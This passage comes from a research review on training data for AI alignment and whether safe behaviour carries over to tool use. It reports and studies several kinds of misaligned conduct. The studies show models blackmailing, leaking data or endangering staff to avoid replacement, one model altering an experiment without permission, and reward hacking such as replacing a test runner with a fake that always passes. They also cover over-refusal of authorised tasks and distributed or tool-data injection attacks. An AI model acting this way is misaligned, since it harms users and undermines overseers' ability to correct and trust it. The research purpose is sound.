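| Olmo 3 7B, two runs | Prompt | 2.1%, 2.0% | 18%, 18% | 1%, 2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Prompt | 1.2% | 27% | 7% |
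| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 1.3% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 3 7B, two runs | Documents | 2.5%, 3.5% | 65%, 39% | 4%, 10% |
| Olmo 3 32B, two runs | Documents | 2.1%, 2.7% | 25%, 15% | 9%, 15% |

Most of these models did much worse on at least one agentic test than on general questions, although they had received no chat-based safety training after learning to cheat. Such a gap is therefore weak evidence that chat training has hidden misalignment. The agentic tests also differ from the general questions in more than format, because they supply a motive and an opportunity for misbehaviour. Golechha and colleagues call the misalignment inconsistent. GPT-OSS 120B changed little when it learned the loopholes from the prompt, and the 7B Olmo model became slightly more misaligned even in a control run with the loopholes closed.

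Another replication gave a clearer result. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but stayed level in runs where it never learned to. Closing the loopholes and using an inoculation prompt each kept misalignment lower. Closing a loophole means the model is never rewarded for cheating. Dropping the cheating episodes after a model has learned to cheat is a weaker measure, and the experiments on hidden traits described earlier give some reason to doubt that it would be enough.

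Jose and Stastny also trained the model on 56,000 documents that presented cheating as acceptable, hoping it would learn to cheat without becoming misaligned in other ways. The model came to describe cheating favourably and defended this view when challenged, but its answers were a poor guide to the effect of further training. After learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with their 0.25 to 0.36, on a scale where 0 is best.

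Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no misalignment in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B after training them on a more varied set of coding environments, though both models learned to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and in some tasks it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. On the six misalignment tests from the Anthropic study, both models scored close to zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitor test, as it had before training. Neither model is immune to misalignment, because both became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad examples instead.

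Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general disposition. Even the cheating carried over mainly to tasks that resembled the training environments. A model that generalises this narrowly is less likely to misbehave elsewhere after learning bad habits in coding, but it may also fail to apply good habits beyond chat. The replications differ in their models, environments and training methods, so it is hard to say which of these determines how far a habit spreads.

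### Why safe conduct may not carry to new tasks

A model trained on many agentic examples can still behave unsafely on a task that none of them covers. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that part of the difficulty lies in safety itself. If a small change in the task can greatly change the right actions, examples from one task are a poor guide to the next. The Lipschitz constant of the rule that maps a task to the right actions measures this sensitivity. It is the largest possible ratio of the change in the rule's output to the change in its input.

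Slutzky and colleagues compare the constants for a simple control problem. In one dimension, a controller tries to keep a state near zero, and each step follows

next state = a · state + b · action + disturbance.

The controller pays a cost of q · state² + r · action² at each step, and the task is the value of q. An "unsafe" controller assumes that the disturbances average out to zero. A "safe" one prepares for the worst disturbances within a fixed limit. Their theorem then gives

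Lipschitz constant of the safe rule ≥ 1 / (|a| (2 + 4b²/r)) × Lipschitz constant of the unsafe rule.

With b and r equal to 1, the factor is 1 / (6|a|). If a is 0.05, the safe rule is at least 3.3 times as sensitive to the task as the unsafe one. If a is 0.2, the factor is 0.83, so the theorem doesn't establish that the safe rule is more sensitive. The theorem doesn't apply when a is above about 0.26. But in simulations the safe rule was consistently more sensitive, even where the theorem gave no guarantee.

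They then trained learners to imitate safe and unsafe teachers. One learner was a small neural network that flew a simulated drone. The other was Llama 3.2 1B, which handled customer records by imitating GPT-5.2. The safe GPT-5.2 teacher had extra instructions, such as to tell the user before saving personal information and to warn about invalid email addresses. The table shows how far the learners departed from their teachers.

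| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Avoids dangerous areas | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Drone | Withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Drone | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Customer records | Ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |

Moving to new tasks raised the language model's error by 57% with the safe teacher and by 7% with the unsafe one. The format and each teacher's rule stayed the same, so neither dependence on the format nor a changed mechanism explains the increase. The new tasks did not overlap with the training tasks, and this matters more for the safe rule because it varies more from task to task.

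A relevance filter that keeps "transcripts with tools" may therefore give the email assistant enough variety to become competent at new tasks, but too little to handle them safely. Learning to pause over changed bank details, for example, teaches it little about when to share a calendar. The evidence is limited, since a model with one billion parameters is tiny by current standards and the errors measure distance from the teacher, not harm.

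### Safety that lasted and safety that carried over

Some results are more encouraging. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four open models on preferences for safe behaviour in tasks with simulated tools, then on preferences for helpful behaviour. The study measures how much of the safety gain survived as

(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only).

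On average, 84% of the safety gain survived later helpfulness training. In the opposite order, only 4–11% of the helpfulness gain survived. Plaut acknowledges that the helpfulness training may have been weak, which would also explain this difference. Because both stages used agentic tasks, the result shows that safety can last through later training, but not that safety learned in chat carries over to tool use.

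The models' initial scores suggest that chat-based alignment training often doesn't carry over to tool use. All four had already had safety training from their developers, yet they scored poorly, as did the 15 other open models in the study. They tended to act at the first opportunity instead of checking. When asked to increase a patient's medication without being told the new dose, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed one, but after Plaut's safety training it asked. Safe behaviour in this benchmark also differs from refusing harmful requests in chat. Most of the requests are legitimate, and for some, such as sending firefighters to a fire, refusing could be among the least safe responses, so a model that carried over the habit of refusing would still get these tasks wrong.

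Safety training on one kind of tool has also carried over to others. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) used 55 file-system tasks to train a defence against attacks that spread a harmful goal over several harmless-looking requests. They tested it on 295 tasks in eight other domains, including databases, online shops and a code-hosting site. Attacks succeeded 41–63% of the time on the three unprotected models and 0–7% with the defence. In a separate test, the protected model refused none of the 50 benign tasks.

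Dai and colleagues left the original model unchanged and added a trained component that reads the whole interaction before each action and passes on a short internal summary, so this was not ordinary fine-tuning. The component worked less well against a different kind of attack, in which the harmful instructions come from the data that a tool returns, while new tools weakened it much less. Against this attack, it reduced the success rate from 20.7% to 13.1% on one model, from 17.1% to 11.8% on another, and from 4.1% to 3.5% on the third.

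These results may be compatible with those of Slutzky and colleagues. In Dai's harmful tasks, the safe action is always to stop, whatever the tool, so the rule should be easy to extend. The safe teacher for customer records had to do something different in each task. If this explanation is right, a model should need fewer kinds of task to learn when to stop than to learn how to proceed safely.

The model also stopped safely more often when it was trained on safe responses it had written itself. It did so in 95% of held-out cases, compared with 56% when the responses came from a different model, Kimi K2.5. A quality filter that checked only whether each response was safe would not have detected this difference.

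*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) examines tasks that a model can complete while respecting a contextual requirement, but that give more reward for breaking it. Safety behaviour learned through reinforcement learning carried over to new tasks and scenarios, and adapted when the model received wider permissions. Learned violations also carried over, and they could become frequent even when only a minority of the training tasks gave more reward for breaking a requirement.

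### Training on examples with tools

The obvious remedy for missing overlap is to add agentic examples. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3 4B on 18,749 examples that mix refusals of harmful agentic requests with benign tool use. The rate of safe behaviour rose from 44.1% to 91.4% on one benchmark, from 60.8% to 100% on another and from 49.1% to 64.5% on a third. But the model became less useful, so some of the improvement may come from general caution.

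This drawback was large in a newer model, GPT-5.5. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) separated whether an action looks risky from whether the model has permission to take it. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorised actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of authorised tasks that looked risky. It would have scored almost perfectly on a test with only unauthorised actions.

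A developer who adds tool transcripts therefore needs cases where an action's appearance gives the wrong impression of whether it is permitted. For the email assistant, one case might be a large invoice with new bank details that the owner has already verified, which the assistant should pay. Another might be a small, ordinary-looking invoice that nobody has approved, which it should not pay.

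## Experiments that vary the alignment data and test far from it

After its Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail while using tools in simulated offices, Anthropic found that a much smaller dataset that hardly resembled the tests worked just as well as training on tasks like the ones the models had failed. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and scored each version on the same honeypot evaluations. The datasets differed in both their similarity to the tests and the quality of their responses, so this is the closest thing to a direct comparison of relevance and quality in alignment data.

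### Correct actions were not enough

The evaluations gave the model opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The original model misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over the three evaluations. To make training data, the researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, in which the assistant has a strong goal and comes across an unethical way to achieve it. A judge model then removed the transcripts in which the assistant used the unethical method. About 10,000 transcripts remained, totalling 30 million tokens.

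These data would satisfy both kinds of filter, since the situations closely resembled the tests and every response made the right choice. A model that copied the demonstrated behaviour in each kind of situation would have almost stopped misbehaving, but the real model still misbehaved in 15% of runs. Filtering with the preference model that Anthropic used in reinforcement learning worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think this preference model had a poor idea of how an assistant should behave in such scenarios, which would have made it a poor judge of the responses.

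The gain may have been small because many of the responses did the assigned task without addressing the temptation. A transcript like that fits the rule "never blackmail anyone", but it also fits "do the assigned task". The two rules call for different actions in a test where blackmail looks like the only way to achieve the goal.

The researchers then generated new responses with an instruction added to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), and deleted the instruction before training. The most effective version told the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The judge again removed any transcript in which the assistant took the opportunity, so both datasets showed the same correct choice, but the new responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of that choice.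 In one, the assistant lists its objections to falsifying performance data, says the comparison it faces is unfair, and decides to make its case through the proper channels. Training on these responses cut the misalignment rate to about 3%, and to about 1% when the researchers enlarged the dataset to 85 million tokens.

### Advice that hardly resembled the tests

In the most efficient dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant, which has no tools, only gives advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to raise a limit on automated defences that might cut off customers. The assistant declines to name a number, explains who should make the decision, and suggests ways to speed up approvals without giving the software more authority.

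| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, filtered for the right choice | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, enlarged | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the step that improves the questions | not stated | 2% |
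| Advice, without the final rewrite of the answers | not stated | 19% |

Filtering the data by resemblance to the tests would have ranked the advice far below the scenarios and discarded it, even though the advice achieved the same result with 28 times fewer tokens. The model trained on advice also did best on the overall measure of misaligned behaviour in a broader automated audit.

The audit matters because training on scenarios like the tests makes the tests less informative. Kutasov and colleagues report that such training lowered the honeypot scores without reducing misalignment on held-out audit measures. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on these scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ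 in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

The last two rows of the table come from removing steps in how the advice was produced. Claude drafted each question, revised it to sound more realistic, and answered it while instructed to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. A fresh copy of Claude then rewrote the answer using the relevant section of the constitution. Leaving out that rewrite raised the misalignment rate to 19%, so advice on dilemmas did very little by itself. The answers before the rewrite dealt with the same kinds of dilemma in the same format, and a judge that checked only for bad advice would probably have passed most of them.

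### What relevance still contributed

How closely the alignment data resembled deployment also mattered. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that where alignment data have a gap, as Anthropic's chat-based data did for tool use, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which includes many stories about AI systems that turn on people. In support of this, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

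The researchers also considered whether the alignment training or the training for other skills had accidentally encouraged the blackmail. They rejected both explanations, partly because alignment improved as they continued reinforcement learning, even in the baseline model. But this reinforcement learning used only tasks about avoiding harm, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of training for other skills.

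A separate experiment made chat tasks with harmful user requests look more like agentic tasks. The researchers left the requests unchanged but added tool definitions that were of no use for them and made the system prompts longer and more varied. Mixing these tasks into reinforcement learning made the honeypot scores improve noticeably faster, although the effect was small. The tools and the system prompts changed together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

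This suggests that the email assistant's developer could easily add relevance by listing the mailbox and payment tools in ordinary chat examples where the assistant has no reason to call them.

### One dataset, two values

The same demonstrations can teach different things to different models. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed this with preferences about cheese. Midtraining is extra training on documents between pretraining and fine-tuning, and a model spec, like a constitution, describes how a model should behave. The researchers wrote two specs for the same cheese preferences, one explaining them by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats in which the assistant prefers, say, cream cheese to Brie.

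The first model preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed these values less strongly, so the chats contributed to the result even though they didn't mention either value.

Cream cheese is both cheaper and more American than Brie, so each chat fits both values equally well. Bayes' rule shows why the earlier documents then decide the outcome. For two possible rules A and B,

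odds of A after the demonstrations = odds of A before × (probability of the demonstrations under A / probability under B).

If both rules predict the same responses, the fraction is 1, and adding demonstrations doesn't change the odds. Fine-tuning is not exact Bayesian updating, but the cheese models behaved much like this. Filtering the chats could not have distinguished the rules either, because every chat fit both. To tell them apart, the developer would need a chat in which the cheaper cheese is the foreign one.

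Whether the email assistant learns to follow the person entitled to instruct it or the latest message may likewise depend on what it learned before fine-tuning. Besides adding transcripts in which that person's instructions differ from the latest message, the developer can first train the model on documents that explain whose instructions count. A full description of what a dataset teaches must therefore also specify the model that will be trained on it.

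### From cheese to blackmail

Li and colleagues also tried midtraining on a more serious problem. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means. They trained models on documents about the spec, then fine-tuned them on single-turn conversations that followed it. In the tests, the model works as a company's email agent and discovers that it may be replaced. It can prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger.

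| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row shows the comparison method, in which the model learns from the reasoning behind each answer as well as the answer. Combining the documents and the conversations worked far better than using either alone. Since the conversations contained no agentic tasks, this is unusually clear evidence that alignment training in chat carries over to tool use.

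The documents mainly reduced the number of demonstration conversations needed. Li and colleagues held the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach a similar misalignment rate. On Qwen3, however, the comparison method caught up at the largest dataset sizes, where both methods had misalignment rates near zero and the test was too easy to separate them. These results also come from a single training run at each dataset size, whereas the figures in the table average four runs.

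Kutasov and colleagues had similar success with documents about Claude's constitution. The documents, together with fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks about avoiding harm. Documents taught the constitution's content better than the same information in question-and-answer form, perhaps because models acquire most of their knowledge from documents.

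### A few examples can override the documents

If earlier training acts like the starting odds in Bayes' theorem, even a few demonstrations that fit only one rule should shift the odds a lot. Suppose documents have made rule A a thousand times as likely as rule B, and each new demonstration is nine times as probable under B. Four demonstrations would make B more likely than A, because 9⁴ is 6,561.

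Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), working outside the big developers, found something close to the cheese result in a larger model. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, they trained models to choose crews for trading ships. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When they tested GLM-4.5-Air on cases where the motives conflicted, the version trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the version trained on the profit documents chose profit 92% of the time.

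They then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Although the documents had totalled 190 million tokens, the first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose profit 46% of the time. In conversation, the first model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

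This means quality filters can have a benefit that a benchmark score might not reflect. In the example of ten thousand transcripts, 5.2% of the responses that passed the filter were bad. If most of them fit the same unintended rule, and few good examples contradicted it, the model might learn that rule. A developer could therefore focus manual checks on the few transcripts where the intended rule and a plausible alternative imply different responses.

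The documents were also a poor substitute for demonstrations. In another experiment, the fine-tuning data demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gain shrank when general descriptions replaced the documents that showed a model following those two clauses. The documents also had much less influence when the researchers used reinforcement learning without written-out reasoning instead of supervised fine-tuning.

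Pretraining may also favour one explanation too strongly for documents to change it. Jose and Stastny's documents failed to stop models that learned to cheat from becoming misaligned. In a second experiment, the documents linked cheating with particular ethical views, and models that learned to cheat then adopted those views. They conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override one the model already has. The cases involving cheese and imaginary trading ships are easy by this standard, because pretraining gives a model little reason to prefer either explanation.

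Stories about AI systems had no clear overall effect on agentic tests in a larger experiment. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) had reported that training on text about misaligned AI made models more misaligned, and that text about aligned AI might do the reverse. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tried the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. One copy was trained on 340 million tokens about AI systems that behave well, another on the same amount about systems that behave badly, and a third on neither. After reasoning training, the three did not differ significantly on agentic tests overall. On chat tests, both kinds of document usually helped, which suggests that their subject mattered more than whether the AI systems in them behaved well.

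This result is compatible with that of Li and colleagues. The OpenAI models had no alignment fine-tuning after training on the documents, so there were no demonstrations that the documents could help them interpret. The documents also described fictional AI systems instead of explaining the rules that the model itself should follow.

### Did the reasons make the difference?

The datasets Kutasov and colleagues compared support the claim that training on the right actions alone is not enough. They do not establish the researchers' stronger conclusion, that reasons matter more than actions, because the datasets differed in several ways at once. Size does not explain the result, since a subset of the comparisons came out much the same when each dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts. But the researchers report no comparison between responses of equal length, and the instruction behind the best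 responses asked for transparency and deference to humans as well as careful thought. Training on advice about dilemmas also achieved little without the final rewrite, even though such advice nearly always includes reasons. The rewrite might have improved the reasons, the advice or the consistency across answers.

Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. The first only stated the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third used the same amount of text as the second to add more detailed rules instead. Both longer specs lowered the misalignment rate, so detail helps even without reasons. The explanations were better than the extra rules at preventing the model from reinterpreting a rule to justify a harmful action.

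| Spec | Rules reinterpreted, Qwen2.5 | Rules reinterpreted, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| More detailed rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with the values behind them | 2% | 0% |

Khursheed and colleagues did not find this advantage when they trained models on three constitutions. One constitution gave no reasons for its rules, one gave only the reason that the constitution required them, and one derived them from a commitment to American interests. The models differed little on tests of honesty and misalignment. When the researchers later rewarded the models for harmful answers, all three learned to give them, and they argued about equally often that the rule against harm did not apply.

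But the reasons in that third constitution were unusual. It told the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. That reason explains how the rule serves another goal, but not why harming people is wrong. Each constitution was also tested with only one training run, on a 20-billion-parameter model, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The disagreement with Li and colleagues may mean that only some kinds of reasons help.

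The ethical content of training data seems to matter beyond its length and format. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) generated two sets of about 18,000 advice conversations and stories by nearly the same process. One set followed Anthropic's constitution, and the other a handbook that covered careful work but left out values. They used each set to train small add-on components for open models with up to 8 billion parameters. In agentic tests on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the constitutional components almost eliminated leaks of embarrassing information. The components trained on careful work made the model easier to trick into giving harmful answers.

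Both sets probably contained reasons, so this experiment tests the effect of what the reasons were about, not the effect of including them. The constitutional components also made the model worse at calling tools. The model has to use its email tool to leak anything, so this may explain some of the fall in leaks.

### Attempts by other developers

Anthropic designed the data, trained the models and ran the tests in *Teaching Claude Why*, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that other laboratories may get different results. A team at Google DeepMind has since adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash, fine-tuning the model on single-turn advice that displayed a list of desirable traits. This improved results to some degree on all four of the team's tests, which included the blackmail-style scenarios and long conversations with a user who has delusions. Midtraining helped on most of the tests, but only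 after many weeks of failed attempts. The team judged that critiquing and rewriting responses was the most important step, but did not test this by removing the step. It also did not compare responses with and without reasons.

The Gemini team found a fault that no filter on individual examples would detect. The team wanted to teach the model when to seek guidance, so it wrote examples in which the assistant asks for clarification of a vague request. Each example was reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The team then had a language model search batches of transcripts for patterns that appeared too often. The email assistant could develop a similar habit if every payment transcript in its training data ended with a request for confirmation.

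OpenAI has obtained broad improvements from a different kind of training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), the researchers replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution, then compared it with a baseline model that received the same amount of training without them. On 53 tests that the researchers had not built for the purpose, the first model scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average. It did better on 44 of them and significantly worse on three. One improvement was less deceptive tool use, although the conversations did not specifically train good behaviour with tools.

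In a stricter version, the added conversations were all about health. The model still beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests about other subjects. On impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. The small model that Khursheed and colleagues trained on a constitution showed no such improvement. The size of the model may explain the difference, and so may the variety of training around the added data.

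Jagadeesh and colleagues agree with Anthropic that good behaviour can spread well beyond the subject of the training data. They rewarded each response according to how well it met criteria written for the target trait, and did not vary whether responses gave reasons. Explicit reasons may therefore be one of several ways to get broad improvement. Many of the tests were OpenAI's own, a weakness the study shares with Anthropic's.

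### A handful of scenarios

The lowest misalignment rates in these studies were measured in a few similar simulated offices. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the original agentic misalignment tests, but *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested it in a new scenario, where an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment on ethical grounds. In 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission, though it told the team each time. The researchers had refined the scenario partly by testing it on this model to find failures, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

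A low rate can also mean that the model recognised a test. Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios after it had finished pretraining the models in *Teaching Claude Why*, so the models can't have read about them, but a contrived story may still look like a test. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* notes that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on prompts resembling honeypots. The two models nevertheless mentioned at similar rates that they were being tested.

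Some failures have involved real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines cases in which Claude misbehaved during cyberattacks it had been told to carry out. Khursheed and colleagues describe one in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything.

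## Bounding and testing what remains uncertain

Test results may rule out some of the ways an assistant could behave in deployment, even when a selection diagram shows that they don't fully determine its behaviour. A developer can work out the worst outcome that fits everything known, decide whether it would be tolerable, and if not, run new tests to narrow the range of possible outcomes.

### The worst case that fits the evidence

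Jalaldoust and colleagues call this approach partial transportability. They consider all the causal models that reproduce the source data and agree with the selection diagram. An error rate is partially transportable if the data and the diagram imply an upper bound on it that holds under all of these models. The lowest such bound is the worst-case error rate. Collecting more of the same data doesn't lower it.

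The search is manageable when each variable has only a few values. In the earlier example of the unrecorded reader, there are four possibilities for any tool task: the assistant behaves as intended whether or not someone is reading, only when someone is, only when no one is, or never. Its behaviour is some mix of these four types, whatever its internal workings. If the mechanism is the same in both settings, the mix is also the same.

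The assistant behaved as intended on 70% of the tool tests. Suppose the company knows that 80% of those tests had a reader, that 10% of tool tasks in deployment will have one, and that readers are equally likely to see every type of task. In the worst mix, 87.5% of tasks are of the "only with a reader" type and the rest are of the "never" type. This fits the tests, because 80% of 87.5% is 70%, but the deployment rate would be 8.75%. In the best mix, the assistant always behaves as intended when nobody is reading, and the deployment rate would be 96.25%. The table adds the chat tasks and shows how further assumptions narrow the range.

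| Assumption about the reader | Lowest rate on all deployment tasks | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 96.8% |
| A reader never lowers the rate | 35.5% | 78.4% |
| A reader raises the rate by 0 to 20 points | 68.6% | 78.4% |
| A reader makes no difference | 78.4% | 78.4% |

If staff chose which tasks to read, they may have read different types of task from those they left unread. In the worst case, the rate for tool tasks is then zero and the overall rate is 29.4%. Jalaldoust and colleagues give a starker example of a hidden common cause. A classifier errs on about 10% of cases in one source setting and 5% in another. The target setting produces labels as the first does and inputs as the second does, so neither mechanism is new. But a hidden factor affects both labels and inputs, and the data don't show how it links them in the new combination. Under the paper's equations, the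 error rate in the target setting could be as high as 96%.

The number of types grows quickly with the number of causes, from 256 for an outcome with three yes-or-no causes to more than four billion for one with five. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore search with neural networks that share components wherever the settings share a mechanism. They also describe an algorithm for finding the predictor with the best worst-case performance.

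A range can be enough for a decision. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* suggests asking whether the proposed action would be justified across the whole range. If the company couldn't tolerate 35.5%, it could record the readers and test again, or keep a reader for every payment.

### Variables that a representation omits

Much of what matters in an email is hard to list as variables. Lin and colleagues, whose work on omitted variables came up under importance weighting, bound the error from everything that a numerical representation of the text leaves out. This includes information that was never in the text, such as who really wrote a message, and information that was lost when a model turned the text into numbers.

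They start with an estimate of the average loss in deployment, which for the assistant could be its rate of unintended behaviour. The estimate combines a predictor of the loss, fitted to labelled source examples and applied to unlabelled deployment texts, with importance weights that correct the predictor's mistakes. Such an estimate is "doubly robust", meaning that it is right if either the predictor or the weights are right. But both rely on the representation, so both can miss the same thing. The resulting bias is at most

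ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

| Term | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| σ | Typical size of the predictor's mistakes, as a root mean square | Estimated from labelled source examples |
| ν | Root mean square of the importance weights, which is large when overlap is poor | Estimated from texts in both settings |
| C_Y | Its square is the share of the remaining variation in the loss that the omitted variables explain | Assumed |
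| C_D | Its square is the proportional increase in the mean squared weight if the weights used the omitted variables | Assumed |
| ρ | How strongly the omitted variables' effects on the loss correlate with their effects on the weights, from 0 to 1 | Assumed |

In the example of the unrecorded reader, σ is about 0.20 and ν about 2.24 if the representation records only the kind of task. Suppose the true rates of intended behaviour on tool tasks are 75% with a reader and 50% without. Then C_Y is 0.16, C_D is 1.73 and ρ is 1, so the bound is 12 points, which equals the fall from 78.4% to 66.2% calculated earlier. If the true rates are instead 85% and 10%, C_Y is 0.48 and the bound is 37 points. The tests give the same σ and ν in both cases, so they can't show which bound applies.

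A developer can choose plausible values for the assumed terms by hiding a known feature, such as task difficulty, and measuring how much it would have explained. The developer then has to judge whether anything still missing could matter more. The bound also assumes that the average loss would be the same in both settings for any combination of seen and unseen variables, and that these combinations overlap between the settings.

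Lin and colleagues tested the approach on GPT-4.1's answers to competition mathematics problems. The source problems came from MATH, a public collection that the model had probably seen in training. The target problems were altered versions, some with only surface changes such as new numbers and others that needed different reasoning. The doubly robust estimate was too optimistic for both kinds, and more so for the problems that needed different reasoning. Because the researchers had the true results, they could calculate how strong the omitted variables must have been, and found they were much stronger when the reasoning had changed.

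When the researchers used simpler language models to represent the problems, most produced almost perfect overlap between the originals and the versions that needed different reasoning, because the representations had lost what distinguished the two sets. A low ν can therefore mean either that two settings are similar or that the representation is too crude to tell them apart.

The other experiments trained small models to minimise the worst case instead of the usual estimate. With product reviews, the researchers built the labels from ten known features and hid some of those features at random. Worst-case training helped more as the hidden features became more important. With real labels for emotion and for hate speech, it helped when the assumed omissions were modest but hurt when they were too strong. The best setting for the product ρ · C_Y · C_D was about 0.8 for emotion and 0.06 for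 hate speech, so there is no safe default. None of the experiments measured alignment.

### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

If an assistant pursues a goal, its past choices may help predict what it will do in a new setting. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out the limits of such predictions. They assume an agent that always takes the action it expects to score best, and whose internal model correctly predicts the effects of every action in its training environment. An observer sees the agent's actions, their effects and the scores, but not the internal model.

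In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. During training, 40% of patients have blood pressure within a certain range. Among these patients, B always works and A works half the time. The AI is then deployed for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure into that range. Which treatment will it choose?

It may seem obvious that it will choose B. But some unrecorded trait, such as fitness, may affect both a patient's blood pressure and how the patient responds to treatment. Training doesn't show how the other 60% would respond with their blood pressure in that range, so the agent's internal model could contain anything for them. In that model, B's success rate across all patients could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, and A's from 20% to 80%. The preference gap, which is the expected score of one treatment minus that of the other,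 therefore has these limits:

lowest gap in favour of B: 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4

lowest gap in favour of A: 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8.

Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If 90% of the training patients had been in the range, with the same success rates among them, B would have scored at least 90% and A at most 55%, so the observer could have predicted B. At those success rates, the observer can predict B whenever more than two-thirds of the training patients are in the range.

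The limits get wider when the assumptions are weaker.

| What the observer can assume | Lowest gap in favour of B | Lowest gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| An exact internal model and a known change | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| An internal model whose probabilities are off by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| A proxy goal that counts at least 90% of real successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Only that the share of patients in the range rises from 40% to 90% | −0.55 | −1 |
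| Only that something about blood pressure has changed | −1 | −1 |

A gap of −1 is the lowest possible, so in the last case past behaviour carries no information about the choice. The limits for the rise from 40% to 90% are conservative, so the true limits may be narrower.

A fine-tuned assistant meets these assumptions only roughly. It may have learned to imitate transcripts without pursuing any single goal, and its developer may not know what it would count as success. That would probably make its behaviour harder to predict. But Bellot and colleagues show that observing an agent in several environments, including ones where an experimenter has set the relevant variable, narrows the limits. The email company should therefore decide at random which tests have a reader, instead of collecting tests that happened to go unread.

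### Designing the tests

These results suggest a procedure for testing whether a filter has preserved the intended behaviour:

1. List the kinds of situation that deployment will contain, along with circumstances that could change the assistant's behaviour but don't appear in the logs.
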